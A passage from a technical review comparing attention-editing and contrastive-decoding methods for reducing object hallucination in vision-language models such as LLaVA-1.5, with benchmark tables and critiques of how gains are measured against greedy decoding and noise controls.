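The bars around $s_j$ mean that negative scores go up too. Before the row is rescaled, each image token's weight is multiplied by $e^{\alpha|s_j|}$. With α at 0.5, a score of 0 leaves the weight unchanged, while a score of 5 or −5 multiplies it by about 12, even though the model had treated the patch with a score of −5 as irrelevant. *PAINT* (2025) objects that PAI boosts all image tokens uniformly and can amplify noise. The boost does vary with the score, but the objection holds because the boost doesn't depend on whether a patch is relevant to the word. An attention sink with a very high score is boosted more than most other tokens.

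PAI leaves the attention weights unchanged in the shallow layers, where the start-of-sequence token does not yet attract much attention. It also runs the model a second time without the image and subtracts a small part of that prediction from the original one, as the contrastive methods do.

With greedy decoding on 500 MSCOCO photographs, PAI reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 46.6 to 24.8 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, from 51.2 to 37.6 per cent for Shikra, and from 32.8 to 26.3 per cent for MiniGPT-4. In the same tests, OPERA lowered the share by only about 2 points for LLaVA and by 16 for Shikra, compared with plain beam search. The paper's beam-search figures for MiniGPT-4 are less reliable because they are identical to the greedy figures for LLaVA, which looks like a copying error.

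On LLaVA, nearly all of the improvement came from the attention edit. With α at only 0.1 and the subtraction unchanged, the share was 47.4 per cent, no better than without PAI. Making the subtraction much stronger had little effect. MiniGPT-4 was more sensitive to the subtraction, which lowered its share from 21.2 to 8.4 per cent at the strongest setting but also made it mention fewer of the objects actually in the image.

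The next table gives CHAIR_s and the F1 score for the objects in the captions. Liu and colleagues stopped increasing α when a model's answers broke down.

| α | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s | F1 | MiniGPT-4, CHAIR_s | F1 | Shikra, CHAIR_s | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.2 | 75.9 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 74.6 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 76.9 | 21.2 | 70.3 | 57.2 | 75.2 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 15.1 | 67.4 | 55.2 | 75.3 |
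| 0.5 | 24.6 | 74.7 | 5.4 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 75.8 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 62.6 | – | – | 37.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.7 | – | – | – | – | 14.4 | 64.9 |

The useful range of α is narrow. LLaVA's output barely changes up to 0.4, improves sharply at 0.5, and at 0.6 avoids most hallucinations but loses 13 points of F1. This is probably because the softmax is exponential, so a small increase in α multiplies the weight of a high-scoring token. MiniGPT-4 needs a much smaller α, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to its having only 32 image tokens.

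PAI helped less with questions than with captions. It raised LLaVA's accuracy on POPE by about one point. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 harder questions, it did not noticeably improve answers about comparisons or spatial relations. For captions, GPT-4V's average rating of LLaVA's accuracy rose from 5.62 to 6.46 out of ten, while its rating for detail barely changed.

### Moving attention away from image sinks

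Some of the attention that PAI increases goes to patches with no connection to the word. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5 attended to the same few irrelevant patches whether the word was "knife" or "cup". These patches lay mostly in the background. Their vectors had extreme values in particular entries, numbers 1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the start-of-sequence token had extreme values in the same two entries. Kang and colleagues use this to identify sinks:

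$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2}}$$

Here *x* is a token's vector and *D* is its number of entries. The denominator is the typical size of an entry, so φ measures how far the larger of the two stands out. A token with φ of at least 20 counts as a sink.

To test whether the model relies on the image sinks, Kang and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to these sinks. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped considerably when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens. This random control makes the test more convincing than masking only the most attended patches. They also measured how much each image token added to the text tokens' vectors, and found that the sinks added much less than other image tokens despite their large attention weights.

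If the sinks contribute so little, their attention should be available for better use. The method redistributes it in three steps:

1. Ignore any head that gives the image less than 0.2 of its attention.
2. Of the remaining heads, select those in which enough of the image attention goes to tokens other than sinks.
3. In the selected heads, take 60 per cent of the weight from every sink, including the start-of-sequence token, and divide it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

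Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the start-of-sequence token, 0.10 to image sinks, 0.30 to other image tokens and 0.10 to ordinary text. Three quarters of its image attention goes to non-sink tokens, which is above the threshold of one half used for hallucination tests. The method moves 60% of the sinks' combined 0.60, or 0.36, to the other image tokens, raising their share from 0.30 to 0.66. Ordinary text keeps its 0.10, whereas PAI takes attention from all text tokens.

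It is essential to select which heads to edit. When Kang and colleagues edited every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on every benchmark in that test. Giving the spare attention to text instead of the image lowered LLaVA's F1 on POPE from 85.9 to 70.3.

The full method improved results on all six models, but its effect on captions was small. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 45.0 to 43.2 per cent, and Qwen2-VL's from 30.5 to 30.1. The reported reduction for the 13B version of LLaVA, from 20.6 to 17.3, is hard to interpret because its baseline is the same figure that Huang and colleagues published for the 7B version with captions limited to 64 tokens. The clearest gains were on MMVP, a test of fine visual differences, where InternVL2's score rose from 51.3 to 56.7.

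### Preserving or strengthening the sinks

Two other papers argue that the sinks are useful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenPenalty*, found that Kang and colleagues' edit helped with short answers but made long captions worse. They suggest that tokens with extreme values hold the context together, so taking attention from them directly destroys information that a long description needs. Their own method, TokenTruth, is meant to reduce excessive attention more gently. It changes the score $s_{ij}$ that token *i* gives to token *j* in head *h* to

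$$w_{ij}=0.9\,s_{ij}-m_h\,|j-i|$$

where $m_h$ is a fixed slope for each head. The second term penalises distance and does not depend on whether a token is a sink. Since the image comes near the start of the sequence, it would suffer most. With the slopes given for a model with 32 heads per layer, an image token 500 positions back would lose about 2 points of score in the mildest head and more than 400 in the strictest. Most heads would then ignore the picture almost completely.

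The code printed in the paper instead sets the distance to zero for all earlier tokens, so a newly generated token receives no distance penalty. Only the multiplication by 0.9 remains, which flattens the attention. If a sink has a score of 5 and an ordinary patch a score of 1, the sink's weight is 55 times as large as the patch's before the change and 37 times as large after it. TokenTruth as printed therefore weakens sinks, but only because it weakens every token with a high score. The paper also mentions a second stage that adjusts heads but gives no formula for it.

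Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, go further and strengthen the sinks. They found dense image sinks in the shallow layers and sparse ones in the deep layers, and that heads with many image sinks helped to prevent hallucination. Their method, EVAS, finds the shallow-layer head with the densest sinks and copies its attention matrix to the other heads in that layer. *TokenPenalty* includes results for EAH, evidently an earlier version of the same method. EAH lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 51.0 to 36.4 per cent, slightly better than TokenTruth's 38.0, but the model's MME counting score fell from 125 to 108.

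### How opposite edits can all report gains

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Three papers report quite different results for Kang and colleagues' redistribution on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object. *TokenPenalty* appears twice because its two tables use different baselines.

| Source of the result | No edit | With redistribution |
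|---|---|---|
| *See What You Are Told* | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| *TokenPenalty*, first table | 51.0 | 52.4 |
| *TokenPenalty*, second table | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| *When Attention Dynamics Matter* | 55.1 | 49.6 |

The baselines differ by 10 points, more than the redistribution changes any of them. *TokenPenalty* reports damage of 1.4 points in one table and 4.4 in another. In the first, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.2 to 14.5 per cent, and the captions named more of the real objects. A model that names more objects has more chances to make at least one mistake per caption, so the reported damage is weak evidence that the edit destroys context.

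The methods also edit different layers. EVAS changes only shallow layers, where the image tokens are still exchanging information, while Kang and colleagues edit selected heads in any layer except the last. Strengthening sinks early and weakening them later would not be contradictory. The term "sink" also refers to slightly different tokens in each paper. Kang and colleagues identify sinks by extreme values in a token's vector, EVAS uses a dense pattern in a head's attention matrix, and DAMRO selects patches by attention inside the image encoder.

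The task matters too, most clearly in VisFlow. In *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call an image token a sink if the attention it receives from other image tokens is more than half the maximum for any image token. Tokens above a twentieth of that maximum count as salient. On POPE, VisFlow multiplies the weights of both groups by 20. On captions, it multiplies the weights of salient tokens by 10 but weakens the sinks, multiplying their weights by 0.4. Darcet and colleagues found that outlier tokens contain information about the whole image, which could be enough to answer whether a kitchen has an oven but too coarse for a detailed description.

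However, the POPE setting does much more than strengthen sinks. If the salient tokens start with 0.10 of a row's attention, multiplying by 20 gives them 2.0 against 0.9 for everything else, which raises their share to 69 per cent. Kang and colleagues' edit also moves a lot of attention to the image, mostly from the start-of-sequence token. Both edits increase the image's influence, which may matter more than how they treat the sinks.

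### Choosing which heads to change

VisFlow also changes heads that attend mainly to text. Tang and colleagues divide these into heads that focus on the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start of the input) and heads that focus on the request and the generated text. In LLaVA-1.5, a head belongs to the first group if its attention to the system prompt exceeds 0.8, and VisFlow reduces that attention by 60 per cent. A head belongs to the second group if its attention to the other text exceeds 0.3, and VisFlow removes that attention entirely in layers 0 to 7. The method then rescales each row of attention weights, so the image receives part of the attention taken from the text.

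Tang and colleagues switched off the four strongest heads of each type to check what those heads do. The captions were limited to 64 tokens. Recall is the share of real objects that the captions mention.

| Change to LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 6.8 | 59.1 |
| Four image heads off | 46.0 | 22.1 | 56.4 |
| Four system-prompt heads off | 20.0 | 6.7 | 58.0 |
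| Four text heads off | 19.0 | 7.2 | 58.4 |
| Four shallow text heads off | 15.0 | 5.7 | 57.4 |
| Four random heads off | 20.0 | 7.4 | 56.0 |
| Full VisFlow | 15.0 | 3.8 | 63.1 |

Switching off four image heads more than doubled the share of captions with a hallucination (CHAIR_s), while switching off four random heads left it unchanged. This is good evidence that LLaVA depends heavily on a few heads to process the image. Switching off four shallow text heads lowered CHAIR_s as much as the full VisFlow method did, although VisFlow's captions included more real objects. Every CHAIR_s figure is a whole number, which suggests that each test used about 100 captions, so a one-point difference may be a single caption.

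On POPE's adversarial questions, VisFlow raised LLaVA's F1 from 73.5 to 84.4. The gain was smaller on MiniGPT-4, from 69.1 to 73.9. VisFlow does not edit individual image tokens in MiniGPT-4, because that model compresses the image.

SPIN, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression* (2025), keeps the heads in each layer that attend most to the image and suppresses the others, repeating the selection for every text token. The paper reports hallucination scores up to 2.7 times lower with F1 maintained, and up to 1.8 times the throughput of competing methods. SPIN may suppress useful heads, because a head that attends little to the image can still contribute visual information from earlier text tokens, which also carry image content.

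Attention Imbalance Rectification (AIR) selects heads by their effect on the output. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) removed each head in turn and measured how much the probability of hallucinated words fell. The 20 heads with the largest effect were mainly in the middle and upper layers of LLaVA-1.5. They gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 2.4 times for the average head and 1.5 times for the 20 heads with the least effect. Their attention patterns were also closer to those of Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built from (cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the least influential heads). Sun and colleagues suggest that these heads retain attention patterns from the text-only model.

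When one of the 20 heads gives more than 0.3 of its attention to text, AIR multiplies that head's text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. For a head with the average text-to-image ratio of 5.1 to 1, this changes the ratio to 0.51 to 3.5, so the image receives almost seven times as much attention as the text. A second step evens out the attention by pulling the weights towards their average.

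With a limit of 256 tokens, AIR lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.8 to 28.8 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, from 43.0 to 21.3 for MiniGPT-4, from 54.7 to 30.1 for InstructBLIP, and from 55.4 to 30.3 for Shikra. Most of the effect came from changing the balance between text and image, which alone lowered LLaVA's share to 32.1 per cent, while the second step alone lowered it to 48.6. F1 rose slightly, so the model did not simply name fewer objects.

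The test selects heads that make hallucinated words more likely, but a head that makes all object words more likely, including correct ones, would also qualify. Measuring each head's effect on correct words as well would separate the two kinds. The rise in F1 suggests that the selected heads are not essential for naming real objects, at least in MSCOCO photographs.

### Following attention from layer to layer

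PADE, short for Positive Attention Dynamics Enhancement, tries to avoid sinks without identifying them directly. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Dynamics Matter*, observed that attention to the important parts of an image rises repeatedly as the calculation moves through the layers. They average each layer's image attention over its heads, subtract the previous layer's values, keep only the increases, and average these over the layers:

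$$P=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\max(0,\;A_\ell-A_{\ell-1})$$

$A_\ell$ is the attention map of layer *ℓ* and *L* is the number of layers. Suppose a patch of the sink receives attention weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04 in five successive layers. The increases are 0.02 and 0.03, which gives a value of 0.0125. A wall patch that receives 0.10 in every layer has a value of 0, even though it receives more attention than the sink patch.

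This works only if the sink is steady. If the attention it receives alternates between 0.10 and 0.04, starting and ending at 0.10, its value is 0.03, higher than the real object's. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that sinks can have sudden spikes, but consider them less regular than the increases on relevant objects. Their evidence for this is mostly a set of attention maps.

PADE then adds the map to the image scores in the final layer, scaling it for each head by the typical distance of that head's image scores from their median. Scaling is needed because the raw increases are tiny compared with the scores. Without it, LLaVA-1.5's result was almost the same as with no correction. PADE also lowers the system prompt's scores, so that the extra attention to the image takes less away from the request and the earlier text.

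The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 55.1 to 48.6 per cent. For the newer LLaVA-NeXT, it fell from 30.2 to 27.8 per cent. In the same test, Kang and colleagues' redistribution reached 49.6 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, so the more elaborate way of finding relevant patches lowered the share by only one more point. PAI reduced it by 2 points, to 53.1 per cent, compared with a reduction of almost 15 points in its own paper with a similar random decoding method. PAI's benefit evidently depends a great deal on the setup.

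PADE worked best in the final layer, the one layer that Kang and colleagues do not edit because they think it has a special role. Lyu and colleagues explain their result by noting that attention to the image is high there but spread over unimportant areas. An edit this late can affect only the last exchange of information before the model chooses a word, so it cannot correct a mistake made in earlier layers, such as interpreting a toaster oven as a microwave.

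### Models that reason before answering

Some newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, which dilutes attention to the image much further. In the earlier softmax example, the image's share would fall from 0.30 to 30/600, or 0.05, after 1,000 new tokens.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports this decline in practice and finds that hallucination increases as the reasoning gets longer. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting* (2025) tested how much the later reasoning needs the picture by removing it halfway through the reasoning and letting the model finish. Accuracy on difficult questions from MathVista, a collection of mathematical problems with images, fell by only about 2 per cent. The model may have been making little use of the picture, or it may already have written down the lengths and angles it needed. In the second case, low attention to the image would be harmless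 unless the model had copied a number wrongly and never checked it.

*Reallocating Attention Across Layers* (2026) attributes errors to poor perception in the shallow layers and to reasoning in the deeper layers that drifts away from the visual input. Its method identifies heads specialised in perception or reasoning and rescales their contributions, rather than simply increasing image attention everywhere. This improved results by about 4 percentage points on average across three reasoning models and five benchmarks. Most such benchmarks score the final answer, so they can miss an invented object in the reasoning.

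### Tuning, fluency and speed

Few of these settings carry over between models or tasks. PAI uses a different α for each kind of model. Kang and colleagues use three thresholds for selecting heads, depending on the type of benchmark, and VisFlow treats sinks in opposite ways for POPE and captions. AIR uses the same multipliers for all four models but has to find the 20 heads for each one, which means testing 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

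Some words may also need more attention to the image and others less. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) describes hallucinations that occur when the model attends too much to the image, as well as the more familiar ones that occur when it attends too much to text. A fixed increase in image attention could make the first kind worse.

Taking attention from the text can damage the writing, because the earlier words are the model's record of what it has already said. Zheng and colleagues found that PAI made captions redundant. In one description of a harbour, the model described the docked boats and their colours in consecutive sentences. Zohrabi and colleagues measured similar repetition after an attention edit. CHAIR does not detect this repetition, because mentioning a real boat twice is not a hallucination. But the damage is not inevitable. On MM-Vet, a test of general abilities, AIR raised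 LLaVA-1.5's overall score from 27.6 to 32.0 and its language generation score from 15.3 to 20.5.

Changing the weights directly can also slow the model down, though this is less visible. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention process the sequence in small blocks and never store the complete matrix of weights. For a prompt of 700 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B's matrices would contain about 500 million weights (700 × 700 for each of 1,024 heads), or about a gigabyte at two bytes each. A method that reads these weights has to use slower code or recalculate them. The extra work is smaller during generation, when each new token adds only one row per head, but it grows with the length of the text.

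PAI's change to the scores could in principle be built into the fast attention code, because it depends only on the score and whether the token belongs to the image. Kang and colleagues' method needs the finished weights to select heads, and PADE needs the attention maps of all the layers. VisFlow limits the extra work by choosing its heads once, while the model processes the prompt. Lyu and colleagues report that PADE runs about as fast as ordinary decoding, but such a comparison can understate the slowdown if the ordinary run also uses the slower attention code.

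## Whether the corrections reduce hallucination or only change how the model answers

A correction can lower the error rate for reasons unrelated to its design, because a decoding method usually changes several things at once. DAMRO subtracts a second set of logits and also discards unlikely words, but Gong and colleagues compared it only with random sampling. Researchers have to test each change separately to find out which one helps.

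### Controls for a decoding method

The simplest control is greedy decoding, which avoids errors caused by randomly drawing an unlikely word. On one hallucination benchmark, *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B hallucinated in 34 per cent of answers with greedy decoding and 36 per cent with ordinary sampling. A method that beats sampling by a few points may therefore do no better than greedy decoding, which needs no second run of the model.

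Another control applies the plausibility constraint without the subtraction. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked about a mobile phone that was not in the picture. The model gave "no" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent, so sampling would sometimes produce the wrong answer. With β at 0.1, the constraint removes every candidate whose probability is below a tenth of the highest, here 9.12 per cent. That excludes "yes", so the model always answers this question correctly.

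For yes-or-no questions, researchers can also add the same number to the logit of "yes" for every question. Adding 0.84, for instance, makes the model answer "yes" whenever its original probability of "yes" is above about 30 per cent. This raises the accuracy of a model that answers "no" too often, although the number contains no information about any image.

The last control replaces the subtraction with random noise of the same typical size and leaves everything else unchanged. If the results are just as good, the second run of the model added nothing useful.

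### More "yes" answers on POPE

Yin and colleagues re-tested VCD, SID and Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), which adds a misleading instruction to the prompt in its second run. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on two parts of POPE. One part uses photographs from GQA, a collection of questions about images. In both parts, half of the correct answers are "yes".

| Questions | Measure | Greedy | VCD | SID |
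|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| | "Yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GQA, adversarial | Accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| | "Yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

Both methods made the model answer "yes" more often in both tests. This helped where the model had said "yes" too rarely and hurt where it already said "yes" too often.

The impaired runs explain the direction of the change. They are supposed to hallucinate objects, but their answers to the MSCOCO questions were mostly "no". Only 28.2 per cent of the answers were "yes" in VCD's impaired run, and 23.6 per cent in SID's. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes".

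Yin and colleagues then tried two changes that do not target hallucination. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible, and the other switched the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the random MSCOCO questions, these changes reached 87.6 and 89.6 per cent accuracy, similar to SID and VCD. On the adversarial questions, they left accuracy at about the 83.6 per cent achieved by greedy decoding, while VCD lowered it to 81.9 and SID to 82.3.

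With sampling, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, averaged over three models and the three settings of POPE's GQA questions, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint explains nearly all the gains. Their figures support this for SID and ICD, but the constraint explains only about 70 per cent of VCD's gain.

*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* proposes its own contrastive method, but also finds only minor gains on POPE over a greedy decoding baseline. MiniGPT-4 performed best without any correction.

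### Captions from three models

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the re-test to detailed captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs. The table gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object. VCD, SID and the noise controls all use sampling with the constraint at its usual strength.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
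|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Noise the size of VCD's correction | 51.4 | – | – |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Noise the size of SID's correction | 51.5 | – | – |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest percentage on every model. On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint alone did better than VCD or SID, so adding the subtraction made the captions worse. On LLaVA-1.5, random noise did as well as SID's subtraction and almost six points better than VCD's.

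Small differences in the table mean little because, with 500 captions, a share near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Greedy decoding, SID and the noise controls are therefore practically equal on LLaVA-1.5. The noise controls did about two points better than the constraint alone, although noise contains no information about the picture. This difference is probably due to chance.

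Bendre and colleagues argue that the constraint helps by making sampling behave like greedy decoding, but this is only partly true of long answers. On 60 open-ended questions, they measured the overlap between two answers as the number of different word pieces found in both, divided by the number found in either. For LLaVA-1.5, the overlap with the greedy answer was 0.34 for plain sampling, 0.41 with the constraint at its usual strength, and 0.97 at its maximum strength. At the usual strength, then, the constraint mainly removes very unlikely words and still leaves a lot of variation.

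These caption results compare subtraction under sampling with greedy decoding alone. Subtraction can also be combined with greedy decoding, but the evidence for doing so is unfavourable for VCD and mixed for SID. Yin and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, VCD raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6 to 25.4 per cent and SID raised it to 24.9. Huo and colleagues, who developed SID, had reported that it lowered the share from 49.6 to 44.2 per cent. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026), which also used greedy decoding for every method, reports 48.0 per cent for SID and 54.6 for VCD on LLaVA-1.5.

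A newer contrastive method had a similar problem. *BTS* (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B additional training, then contrasted its predictions with those from a run without the image. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated was significantly higher, by 0.5 to 4.5 points, than with greedy decoding on the original model.

### Whether the subtraction targets errors

A useful correction should lower the score of "yes" more when "yes" is wrong than when it is right. Bendre and colleagues tested this on 9,000 POPE questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" correctly 3,453 times and wrongly about 260 times. For each "yes", they measured how much a method changed the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". They calculated an AUROC, the probability that the method pushed a random wrong "yes" further towards "no" than a random correct one.

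| Method | AUROC | Average change for right answers | Average change for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.60 | +3.32 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| SID | 0.691 | +3.11 | +1.61 |

VCD's AUROC is no better than chance. It pushed 96.5 per cent of the wrong answers further towards "yes".

A result near chance could also mean that the test is too crude to detect a real effect. To check, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial correction from a classifier that estimates from the model's hidden states whether the object is present. This correction reached an AUROC of about 0.89, so the test can detect a selective method. They also added a small selective component to each real correction and increased it until the AUROC clearly changed. For VCD, a component of 0.15 was enough, which is 1/24 of the typical size of its correction. The fraction was 1/18 for SID and 1/9 for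 ICD.

SID's correction contains some information about errors, so the case against it is weaker than Bendre and colleagues suggest. They consider the relation too weak to be useful, because whether an answer was wrong explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in the correction. But only 7 per cent of the "yes" answers were wrong, and with groups this unequal, even a moderate difference explains little of the total variation. The correction is still flawed, because it pushes most wrong answers towards "yes".

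VCD and SID were both less accurate than a constant shift, and both improved when their corrections no longer varied between questions. Greedy decoding answered 85.49 per cent of the questions correctly, VCD 85.04 and SID 85.89. Adding 0.84 to every "yes" gave 86.86 per cent, though Bendre and colleagues chose 0.84 using the same questions, which gives it a small advantage. They also replaced each method's corrections with their average, which needs no tuning. This raised VCD's accuracy to 86.48 per cent and SID's to 86.43.

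For every method and model, the subtraction had usually raised the logits of the hallucinated object words that appeared in captions. This count is probably biased, because a word is more likely to appear in the caption if the correction favoured it. Bendre and colleagues therefore also examined the ten leading candidates at each step. Among these, SID's average logit change was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones in all three models, while VCD showed no consistent difference. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, SID raised real objects by 0.51 and lowered hallucinated ones by 0.19. SID's subtraction therefore tends to favour real objects, but not strongly enough to produce better captions than greedy decoding.

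### How far the re-tests apply to DAMRO

Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested DAMRO. It uses the same subtraction and constraint as the methods they tested, and its published gains are also measured against sampling. Like DAMRO, SID chooses image tokens by attention, but makes the opposite choice.

On POPE, DAMRO gave more correct "yes" answers overall and more false ones in the adversarial setting, which fits the pattern of a shift towards "yes". Its caption results are harder to dismiss, because it halved the share of LLaVA-1.5's short captions with a hallucinated object, a much larger reduction than the constraint alone achieved in either re-test. However, VCD also achieved a large reduction in the same experiment, despite doing worse than greedy decoding on captions in both re-tests, so the experiment seems to favour contrastive methods in general. Measuring how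 much DAMRO's choice of tokens contributes would require comparing it with greedy decoding and with the constraint alone.

AvisC is more similar, because it also keeps highly attended tokens for its second run. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) found that AvisC performed somewhat worse than greedy decoding. However, the paper presents SID, a competing method, as its own contribution, so its comparison is not neutral.

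*MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) contains the only independent test of DAMRO itself. It applied seven corrections, including DAMRO, to LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-Med-1.5, two models for medical images. The table covers 5,587 closed questions about chest X-rays and 490 open ones. CHAIR measures hallucinated content in the open answers, and recall measures how much of the correct content they include.

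| Correction | Closed questions, accuracy (LLaVA-Med / 1.5) | Open questions, CHAIR (LLaVA-Med / 1.5) | Open questions, recall (LLaVA-Med / 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 / 68.4 | 20.9 / 19.7 | 25.2 / 13.3 |
| DAMRO | 70.0 / 65.4 | 19.3 / 18.3 | 31.2 / 14.9 |
| OPERA | 73.2 / 74.2 | 16.4 / 21.0 | 27.6 / 19.1 |
| PAI | 72.6 / 73.1 | 27.3 / 24.1 | 29.5 / 7.8 |

On the closed questions, DAMRO did not change one model's accuracy and lowered the other's by three points. On the open questions, it slightly reduced hallucination and raised recall on both models. This is modest evidence in its favour, although the comparison does not separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the constraint. OPERA and PAI helped more with closed questions, but PAI increased hallucination in the open answers.

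Chang and colleagues also tested errors of medical knowledge and failures to consider a patient's history. The corrections were less effective against the knowledge errors and largely failed on the patient-history errors, as expected, since they are designed to strengthen the influence of the image.

### OPERA and PAI against greedy decoding

The re-tests of contrastive decoding do not cover methods that penalise or edit attention. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, OPERA and PAI both did better than greedy decoding. The next table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 MSCOCO photographs and the 1,004 images of AMBER. Coverage is the share of an image's objects that the description mentions.

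| Decoding | MSCOCO, captions with a hallucinated object | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, hallucinated share of mentioned objects | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.8% | 32.0% | 6.9% | 51.0% |
| Beam search | 50.0% | 35.5% | 7.8% | 49.7% |
| OPERA | 42.9% | 28.3% | 6.8% | 47.3% |
| PAI | 29.8% | 18.4% | 4.2% | 50.7% |

OPERA's advantage over greedy decoding on AMBER seems to come mostly from naming fewer objects. Coverage fell by 3.7 points, while the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated hardly changed. OPERA is built on beam search, and compared with beam search alone it lowered that share by a point. It also did better on Shikra, where it lowered the share from 10.6 to 8.2 per cent with almost no loss of coverage.

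PAI provides stronger evidence that these methods can do more than make a model cautious. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the hallucinated share by more than a third and left coverage almost unchanged. It also beat greedy decoding on the other three models in the MSCOCO test. For VCD, Wang and colleagues' MSCOCO results mostly agree with the re-tests. VCD improved on the nucleus sampling it was combined with on all four models, but it beat greedy decoding only on Shikra.

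PAI still lacks an equivalent of the noise control, such as a test that raises the attention scores of randomly chosen tokens by the same amount. Without one, it is unclear whether the improvement comes from attending to the image or from disrupting the way the model usually continues its text. The effect also varies in size between experiments, and Lyu and colleagues found a reduction of only two points with PAI.

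Results from a related method suggest that editing attention can improve accuracy without losing content. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) shifts attention by an adjustable amount, so users can accept a lower F1 to get fewer hallucinations. On Qwen2-VL, one setting reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 30.0 to 21.0 per cent at about the same F1. Another raised F1 from 77.1 to 78.3 while also lowering hallucination.

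### Lost content and abilities

A model can avoid errors in a description by leaving out anything uncertain. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues call this risk suppression in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026). They tested six methods on the 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, using CHAIR, AMBER and MMStar. MMStar is a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen because answering them requires the image.

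Two of the six methods are based on attention. CAAC adjusts the attention weights on image tokens. AGLA adds the logits from a partly masked image to those from the full image, so that relevant regions have more influence.

| Model | Decoding | CHAIR_s | Recall of real objects | AMBER coverage | MMStar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Greedy | 46.6 | 79.6 | 48.7 | 32.8 |
| | CAAC | 38.2 | 74.4 | 48.3 | 32.5 |
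| | AGLA | 55.2 | 78.2 | 51.0 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Greedy | 33.0 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 33.6 |
| | CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 33.5 |
| | AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 32.9 |
| InstructBLIP | Greedy | 50.8 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 32.0 |
| | CAAC | 38.6 | 72.8 | 51.6 | 29.9 |
| | AGLA | 51.0 | 72.4 | 54.0 | 33.8 |

CAAC reduced hallucination on all three models, but on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP the captions also left out more real objects. On LLaVA-NeXT the reduction was small, and recall did not fall. Some of the researchers had developed CAAC, so they had no obvious reason to present it unfavourably.

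AGLA reduced hallucinated captions only on LLaVA-NeXT, where recall fell by five points. Its published code uses sampling by default, while the baseline here uses greedy decoding. AGLA's poor results on the other two models may therefore come partly from sampling.

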